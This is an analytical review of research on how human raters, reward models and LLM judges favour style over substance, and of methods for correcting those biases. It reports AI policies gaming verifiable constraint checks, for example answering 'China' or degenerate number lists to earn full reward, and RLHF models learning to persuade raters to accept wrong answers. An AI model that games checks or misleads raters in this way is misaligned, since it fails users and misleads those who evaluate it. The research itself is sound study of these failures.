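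Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether the style of an answer affects how well people spot its errors. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, and in simpler or more complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers compared those marks with their own more careful annotations. The crowd workers missed many factual errors overall and were especially likely to miss them in assertive answers, so an assertive tone changed how accurate people thought an answer was.

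Asking raters about accuracy separately may not fix the problem. If a confident tone hides errors, it will raise the accuracy rating along with the overall preference, and the two will seem to confirm each other. Hosking and colleagues also found preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive than their improvement in quality would explain. The models they used are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. There is still reason to expect some effect, because a rater who doesn't know the subject has little to go on except how the answer sounds.

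### Familiar wording

People may also prefer text simply because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and show how it could make a model's writing more formulaic. They assume that the rater's score has two main parts:

score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the starting model)

The starting model assigns high probability to conventional wording. Raters give extra credit for such wording if α is positive and are indifferent to it if α is zero.

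Putting this score into the formula behind DPO, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), gives:

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

The exponent on the starting probability is greater than one whenever α is positive, which makes likely answers more dominant. Suppose a story could open at a funeral or at a bus depot, the two openings are equally good, and the starting model is three times as likely to choose the funeral. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the trained model is nine times as likely to choose the funeral, even if no rater thinks it is the better opening. If α is 0.2 and β is still 0.1, the trained model is 27 times as likely to choose it.

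Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. People tended to rate an answer as more helpful if language models without post-training assigned its wording a higher probability. This effect may not be entirely bias, because two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and the more probable one may have been easier to understand.

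Still, the formula suggests that even a slight human preference for the familiar could lead training to strengthen the pull towards the most obvious choice, which Justis Mills saw in the grief stories by R1 and OpenAI's model. This would explain stock themes and images better than it would explain eyeball kicks, which catch the reader's attention by being strange. In R1's case, human taste could have affected the helpfulness reward only indirectly.

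### Claude against five famous authors

The New York Times gave its readers a quiz that paired short passages by well-known writers with passages by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was given each original and told to write its own version in its own voice. The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists the readers' choices.

| Original passage | Preferred the human | Preferred Claude |
|---|---|---|
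| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

Claude's passages got 51% of the choices, averaged over the five pairs. The post's author preferred the human passage every time and was baffled by the result. In one pair, the Le Guin passage warns about the side effects of magic and ends by observing that lighting a candle casts a shadow, which is true of real candles and also fits the argument. Claude's version sounds wise, but its examples don't support its point. Its healers warn that a fever cured in one place will rise again somewhere else. The author objected that this doesn't show a remedy having a cost, because nothing suggests that the cure caused the new fever.

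Almost half of the readers chose it anyway, which fits the idea that a brief comparison rewards writing that sounds wise. But an even split could mean either that half of the readers strongly preferred Claude's passage and half strongly preferred Le Guin's, or that nearly everyone found the two about equally good and picked almost at random. Close readers also disagreed. One commenter admired Claude's answer to Mantel, a paragraph about letters with several meanings, and argued that the paragraph itself had several meanings. Even the post's author considered the Sagan passage the least impressive of the five originals.

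The quiz shows that Claude can write a few sentences that many newspaper readers enjoy as much as a famous author's. It is much weaker evidence about whether readers prefer style to substance, because a passage taken out of a novel loses most of the substance the novel gave it. Readers also saw only five passages by Claude, too few to notice the repetition that critics of AI prose complain about.

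### Can training teach models to convince people of wrong answers?

A preference for style would be more worrying if training on it taught models to hide their mistakes. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported this effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

Wen and colleagues trained models on each of two tasks. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. In APPS, it had to write a program to solve a problem. The researchers then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and compared those decisions with the true answers.

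Training made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading test and 18.3 points on the programming task. Wen and colleagues said this happened under a standard training procedure, without anyone asking the models to deceive.

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the procedure was less standard than it seemed. On the reading test, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether the argument sounded convincing but could not check it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the story. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the full ones and judged that 88.6% of those used in training lacked the information needed to answer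 the question.

A policy in that position can't learn to answer correctly. When the researchers reran the original training, each model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of cases and arguing for it. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The training code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to check.

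The researchers then repaired the reading test for one of its two reward models, a general one trained on human preferences. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% afterwards, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

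In a further test, the researchers took the full stories away again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the models couldn't improve, but it can't be the only reason the original models got slightly worse. The newer model or the revised instructions must have mattered too, and the researchers didn't test those separately.

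Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward model's view deliberately, because real raters can't read a long document for every answer they check and often judge an argument without the evidence behind it. They also said that many training systems shorten their inputs. Their account of raters fits some rating work, including that of the rater who compares explanations of a lease without having the lease. The reply is a weaker defence of also hiding most of the story from the policy, because a model that can't find the right answer gets no more reward for trying.

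The human results still accurately describe those particular models. People did accept more of their wrong answers, and the re-analysis included no new human study. It also did not retrain the programming models or test the reading task's other reward model, although that model had also been trained without the stories. The researchers who found the bugs agree that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the results no longer support the broader claim that ordinary training, with enough information for both the policy and the reward model, produces this effect at anything like the reported size.

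The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that training will favour arguments that merely sound right if the reward depends on an argument the judge can't check and the policy can't find the right answer. The repaired models gave more correct answers, but their remaining wrong answers might also have become more convincing. The re-analysis didn't test this with people.

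## Do reward models and AI judges amplify these preferences, and can they be corrected?

People's preference for longer answers is often mild, but Singhal and colleagues found that reward models can follow length much more closely. In WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions that people compared in pairs, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. When a reward model trained on those labels scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The pattern was similar on two other datasets. For technical answers from Stack Exchange, labeled by upvotes, the longer answer won 59.6% of pairs and the correlation was 0.55. For RLCD, a set of machine-written conversations with automatic labels, the figures were 63.1% and 0.67.

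Even a reward model that exactly reproduced the 55.7% preference for longer answers would exaggerate it once developers used the model. If the model scored two answers on length alone, best-of-n selection would always pick the longer one, and training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer one by about ten.

Length is also easier for a reward model to learn than most of what raters respond to. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model usually scored the longer answer higher, and it did so in nearly all of its confident mistakes. Most of what it learned seems to have come from a small group of easy pairs.

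### What a reward for length alone can do

Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Answers grew longer on all three datasets. To see how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured the gain within each group.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

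reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5. A panel of prompted OpenAI models, used in place of human raters, compared the results with the starting model's answers.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
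|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A simple preference for long answers doesn't quite explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the policy trained only for length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers, at 141 tokens, but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also made answers longer, and the judges liked them less. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

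Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful. But apart from a preference for length, what the reward models had learned from thousands of comparisons added almost nothing to the win rate. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and newer reward models have different problems with length.

### A hundred pairs about lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few biased labels it takes to create a preference for formatting. They removed every pair in which either answer contained a format they were studying from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4, which left 71,600 pairs. They then added a few pairs in which an answer with a list, or with bold text, always beat one without.

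A reward model trained on the filtered data preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about a hundred list pairs, equal to 0.14% of the data, raised that to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

So few pairs could have such a large effect because the rest of the data contained no lists, so every list the model saw was in a winning answer. In an ordinary dataset, lists also appear in losing answers, which would offset some of the effect of a hundred biased pairs. The experiment shows how readily a reward model learns a consistent formatting rule, but not how strong a rule it would learn from ordinary labels.

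The bias carried over to the answers users would see. When a reward model biased towards bold text and lists chose the best of 256 answers, the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. DPO also increased both shares. In a repeated version of DPO, the policy wrote new answers each round and the reward model labelled them. One round with about 20,000 pairs had roughly the same effect as a single pass over 60,000, and later rounds increased the shares further. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can change its format more easily than it can improve its content, so repeated training changes the format first.

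The reward model trained on filtered data also pushed the policy towards bold text and lists. Evidently, a feature can still affect a reward model's scores after it has been removed from the preference data. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues built their reward models from a chat model that already used a lot of formatting.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared models' preferences with people's. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (touching on many aspects of a question without explaining any of them).

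For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to contain more of it. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the result to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both versions would probably share any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting. In one illustration, a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

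Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid raters judged four of the features, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged vagueness themselves because most of those questions were about technical research. They then measured how often a model chose the version with more of the feature (skew) and how often its choice differed from the human majority's (miscalibration).

Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs on average. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. On both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of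 pairs. The models' strong preference for lists therefore mostly reflected human preferences, at least on these questions.

Similar averages can also hide disagreement. The reward models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 40% of those pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

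The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. By that measure, agreement about length was 71.9%, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six. A model could hardly match such votes closely. Agreement about vagueness was much higher, at 85.7%, so rater disagreement is a weaker explanation for the models' failure there, although the voters were the researchers who had defined the feature.

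### Where the preferences came from

To look for the source of the models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Reward models trained on the full collection could have learned these patterns as general rules. Across the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

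The evidence tracing the models' preferences to the training labels is more convincing for some features than for others. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had similar correlations with the training labels and with the raters' choices in the experiment, so bias in the labels doesn't explain very well why the models diverged from people on those features. The researchers also didn't train a new reward model from scratch on balanced data, which would have tested whether the labels caused the preferences.

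They tried to correct the finished models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding artificial examples with a chosen feature changed. They found training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which stayed labelled as rejected. Between 500 and 1,000 such examples per feature, in some cases mixed with ordinary examples, were enough to change the models' behaviour.

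| Feature | Change in how often models chose it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The added feature always appears in the losing answer in the artificial examples, so they train a model to penalize it. That helps if people dislike the feature. People liked structure, however, and the models' preferences already matched theirs, so this training could do little to reduce disagreement and might increase it.

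### Judges that rank models

LLM judges have similar preferences. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers with and without various formats, it preferred those with bold text 89.5% of the time, those with emojis 86.75% and those with an opening such as "Sure" 88.75%. Arena's voters showed milder preferences. FsfairX, the reward model that scored a false answer about autumn leaves above a correct one, preferred the version with bold text 95.5% of the time.

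In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues built SOS-Bench, a large collection of existing tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests. A model could therefore rise in a judge's ranking without improving in any of these areas, so a high win rate is poor evidence of safety or accuracy. The judges' choices may still have value, because a clear explanation can help someone without improving a score on a knowledge test.

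Averages on reward-model benchmarks can also hide a dependence on style. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points to results on RM-Bench, which compares correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The top-ranked reward model averaged 70.1%. It was right 89% of the time when style favoured the correct answer, but only 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing, when style favoured the incorrect one.

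AlpacaEval, which has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, deals with one such bias statistically. Like Arena's style control, its length-controlled version adds a length term to the formula for winning. It then asks what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. In simplified form:

P(model wins) = sigmoid(strength + γ × length difference)

Suppose a model has a strength of 0.2, its answers are typically one unit longer than the reference model's, and γ is 0.5. The model will win about 67% of comparisons. Setting the length difference to zero gives sigmoid(0.2), so the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

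Length control doesn't fully separate the score from length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told one model to write answers of different lengths, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since asking for a shorter answer also changes what it can include. The correction adjusts the final ranking but not the judge's individual verdicts, so developers who train on those verdicts still train on the judge's preference for longer answers.

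### Subtracting a direction from the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected the reward model's scores without retraining the model. Their method uses h, the list of numbers that represents an answer inside the model just before the final layer turns it into a score. If a bias corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists, removing that direction from h should remove the bias.

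For length, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect correct answers to mathematics questions, each in a concise and a verbose version.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record h at the end of each answer.
3. Average h over the verbose answers and over the concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
4. For any new answer, measure how far h points along p, subtract that part, and let the final layer score what remains.

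The last step is:

corrected h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how much of the direction p is present in h, and α sets how much of it to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

A small example shows why the paired answers need to be equally correct. Suppose h has only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, and the score is 0.5 × length + correctness. If p is (1, 0), removing it leaves a score that depends only on correctness. But if the verbose examples were also more often correct, p might be (0.8, 0.6). A correct answer of average length, with h = (0, 1), would then become (−0.48, 0.64). Its score would fall from 1 to 0.4, although it had never benefited from its length.

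Fein and colleagues tested five reward models and found that length bias no longer always favoured longer answers. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred verbose answers, as expected. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to avoid that bias, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced the bias in both cases.

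The method also worked on the bias against hedged answers. Before the correction, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, each model preferred hedged answers on questions where it could not identify the right answer, and still preferred direct answers on the rest. The correction helped three of the five models with their bias towards answers in certain positions in a list.

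With all the corrections combined, average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-64 test on mathematics questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. A full correction can also be too strong. In a test of whether reward models favoured statements of high confidence only for correct answers, it raised one model's score from 0.18 to 0.39 but cut another's from 0.35 to 0.13. At half strength, the second model kept its original score.

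Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with users who were right. Agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong overlap inside the model, much as length and correctness did in the small example.

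Fein and colleagues judged another bias too closely tied to content for a simple correction. All five reward models' scores correlated slightly with how typical an answer's wording was of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. If a reward model gives higher scores to one model family's phrasing, training could spread that phrasing to other families. That would be another way for models from different companies, such as R1 and OpenAI's, to end up sounding alike, but the researchers couldn't test OpenAI's models because the method needs their word probabilities.

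### Other corrections and unknown biases

Singhal and colleagues added training pairs in which a real answer to a question was preferred to an answer to a different question. These pairs did not target length directly, but they reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT without lowering accuracy. Another method, ODIN, trains the reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for everything else, and then discards the length output.

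In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) corrected for length by fitting a smooth curve to reward against length across many answers and subtracting it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on five reward models. Across all answers, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

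Those results are compatible because some prompts get longer answers than others. Suppose requests for recipes produce long answers that also score well. Those high scores will make the curve rise with length, so subtracting it will penalise the longer of two recipes even if the reward model scored them equally. Best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, so it depends on the second correlation. For one reward model, the correction reduced best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics questions from 71.5% to 67.9%.

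All of these methods require someone to name the bias first. Lamparth and colleagues describe an automated audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) that searches for unnamed biases. It rewrites answers to add a candidate feature without changing their length, then looks for features that raise the reward but make a strong LLM judge favor the answer less. For one leading Skywork reward model, 10 of 17 candidates met both conditions, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The LLM judge is also biased, so the audit may miss biases that the judge shares with the reward model.

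### Where does the pressure go?

Correcting one bias may make another worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. A reward model usually favours several related surface features at once. If developers stop rewarding one, training still pushes the policy towards the others, and may push harder.

Their mathematics allows a simple illustration. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confident tone. Among the starting model's answers, each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between them. With β set to 1, training changes the averages by:

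change in length = length weight + ρ × confidence weight

change in confidence = confidence weight + ρ × length weight

| Correlation between length and confidence | Reward for length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | kept | +0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | removed | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | kept | +1.25 | +1 |
| 0.5 | removed | +0.25 | +0.5 |

A negative correlation between length and confidence is plausible, because hedging adds words. In that case, the reward model's preference for longer answers was limiting the policy's confidence, and removing that preference makes the policy more confident. If the starting model's longer answers were instead its more confident ones, the same correction to the same reward model would make the trained policy less confident.

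The usual tests can't distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or a correction that went too far. They score a fixed collection of answers, which doesn't show how features vary together in the answers of whichever model developers train next. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this: even a test that used the true quality of every answer in its collection could give identical results in all three cases. Developers can tell the cases apart by running the corrected reward model on a real policy and measuring several features of the output.

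They demonstrated the problem by training a small Llama model with a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They ran each setting four times and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where a model must produce the answer and state how confident it is.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Stated confidence |
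|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The heavier penalty shortened answers as intended and left the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, unchanged. But the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while expressing slightly more confidence, and its confidence became a less reliable indicator of which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty must have been responsible. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them.

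It is less certain that the harm came from substitution. Other researchers have found that reward models give higher scores to otherwise identical answers that state more confidence, which fits the explanation. But Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether this happened in their own runs, or whether the penalised policies refused more questions. The heavier penalty also went beyond correcting a bias towards longer answers, making them shorter than they had been before training. The lighter penalty returned answers to about their original length, and the changes seen with it were small enough to be chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a strong length penalty can do damage that the usual checks miss, but weaker evidence that a well-judged one would.

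Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None measured enough to establish that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five of the works, the correction lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method. One of those two was the direction-removal method by Fein and colleagues, whose group overlaps with Lamparth's. When reward models picked the best of 64 candidate answers, the method improved the choices of four of the five models and worsened those of the fifth.

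They recommend testing each corrected reward model with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. They acknowledge that this would still miss a shift towards any unmeasured feature.

### When people want the longer answer

The simplest way to remove length bias is to balance the training data so that longer answers win as often as they lose. When Singhal and colleagues did this by discarding surplus pairs, the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. It fell by 8.1 points on Stack Exchange and 6.9 on RLCD. Some drop is expected if the test labels still favour longer answers, because the model can no longer use length to predict them.

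The policies' answers are more informative, and the results were mixed. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with balanced data wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and the simulated raters preferred it 57% of the time. On RLCD, they preferred it only 44% of the time. Balancing had also failed to remove the length bias there, since the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

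In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked separately at prompts where people had favoured the longer answer. Lamparth and colleagues report that balancing the data and separating out length as ODIN does each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. After training with balanced data, the policy gave answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before preference training. The policy won 25% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost 45%.

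Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the separate output for length and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so a longer answer can still score higher when the question calls for detail. The resulting policy wrote 228 tokens on average, compared with 261 for the policy trained without correction. GPT-4o preferred the corrected policy in 37% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 28%. These results come from one training run scored by an LLM judge, and the researchers did not check whether the policy had become more confident or more sycophantic.

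## What happens when models are trained to satisfy format constraints?

Checking constraints with code, such as a program that counts words, avoids the biases toward confident wording and bulleted lists that reward models and LLM judges pick up. But the program checks only the constraint, so an answer can pass without being useful to the person who asked. This matters little in an occasional test but much more when a policy trains on the checks for hundreds of steps, because it can learn to produce such answers.

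### What IFEval's programs check

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts designed to be scored without human raters or an LLM judge. They excluded instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard for success, and collected 25 types that a short program could check. These include word limits, required and forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, all lowercase letters, no commas, and ending with an exact phrase. They added one to three of these instructions to each of a set of ordinary requests, removed illogical combinations, varied the phrasing and checked every prompt by hand.

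Strict scoring checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, so it can fail an answer for a trivial reason. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent a match. Loose scoring therefore checks eight versions of the answer: the original, and every combination of removing the bold and italic markers, the first line and the last line. The answer passes if any version does. This keeps an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" from failing an answer, but it can also pass an answer that is over the word limit if removing a line brings it under. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

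Neither method checks whether the model did the task. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer is John Gamgee, London, 1876. The program only counts words, so "Napoleon, Paris, 1804" or the single word "ice" would also pass.

That was a reasonable omission in 2023, when models had not trained on these checks and had no reason to answer "ice".

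### Did models learn the skill or the test?

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Some developers had trained on very similar material. Nvidia built training prompts for Nemotron-4 340B from IFEval's own list of constraint types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the skill carried over to constraints that models had not seen. Its benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new constraint types to 300 previously unreleased prompts from real conversations. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires the response to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

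Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval. The gap in scores isn't enough to show this, because they chose difficult constraints. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20, with similar changes to other constraints. It did worse than a model trained on the same ranges as the test. If it had learned to count sentences in general, it should have adapted more easily to the new limits.

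*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports similar fragility on reworded and modified IFEval prompts. The best open model in its comparison fell from 92.1% to 71.0%, and the weakest from 58.0% to 22.2%. Some of that drop is expected, because the lower figures measure reliability over ten versions of a prompt.

Scores on both benchmarks have since risen. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed an open 27-billion-parameter model at 95.0% on IFEval in June 2026. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 had the top score on Artificial Analysis's *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. IFBench rankings can differ sharply from rankings of general ability. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built IFBench, reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall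 index. An Artificial Analysis staff member suggested that laboratories put more of their training into coding and tool use, which does little for instruction following.

A low score might also mean that a model answers the request at the expense of the constraint. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Three LLM judges rated from 1 to 10 how well each answer dealt with the request. All the models did well on the plain requests. Adding constraints lowered their ratings, and the largest drops were among the models that satisfied the most constraints. The judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 9.33 for one explanation. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the constraint check but received 2.00.

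### Turning the checks into a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on such checks. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They added constraints to requests from its fine-tuning data. The constraints came from IFEval and from IFTrain, a set of 29 further types they wrote for training. The model wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and programs scored each answer by the constraints it met. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

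The policy's IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFBench gain shows that some of the skill transferred, since none of those constraints were in the training data. On constraints about individual words, such as not repeating any, the score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But the AlpacaEval 2 judge preferred the policy's answers less often, and its win rate fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics changed much less, with MMLU falling from 68.7 to 66.4 and GSM8K from 84.3 to 83.2.

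In one extreme case, the prompt describes a flower shop that sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and sells 25 more a day for every yuan it takes off the price. The task is to find the price reduction that maximises daily profit. The answer is 19.6 yuan, which gives a profit of 10,404 yuan. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords including "shoulder", and at least six highlighted passages. The policy repeated the keywords in bold many times without mentioning the flowers.

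Nobody running a flower shop would ask for that combination of constraints. The researchers had attached them at random, so the prompt had no natural answer that satisfied them all, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints can seem contrived. The policy could still have solved the problem and then added the keywords, but solving it would not have increased the reward.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, measured a similar collapse while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on IFTrain. Its median answer fell from 114 words at the start to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers scored at least 0.8 out of 1 with fewer than 30 words. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times, the model wrote "China" and received full marks.

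Short answers score well because many constraints forbid something, and every extra word is another chance to break the rule. Suppose each word has a 1% chance of doing so. A 200-word answer then passes about 13% of the time, while a 20-word answer passes about 82%. A policy can therefore raise its reward sixfold by writing less, without lowering its error rate per word. When a constraint sets a minimum length instead, repeating a few safe words similarly reduces the risk of breaking a rule.

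### Was worse writing just the price of obeying?

The fall on AlpacaEval is not conclusive, because its judge is biased towards certain styles, including longer answers. A policy that had only become more concise might score lower too. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers against the prompts with the constraints removed, and the starting model got higher ratings. But a judge that isn't shown a constraint may penalise an answer for obeying it. For example, even the best possible summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet will read oddly.

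Yoon and colleagues offer a way to separate the quality lost by obeying constraints from the quality lost by taking shortcuts. They trained five model set-ups, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding them only for satisfying constraints. On IFBench, average constraint satisfaction rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating from GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality also fell, by 1.26 points, on prompts where a model had met the constraints both before and after training. Obeying the constraints can't explain that drop, because the starting model had already obeyed them with a better answer.

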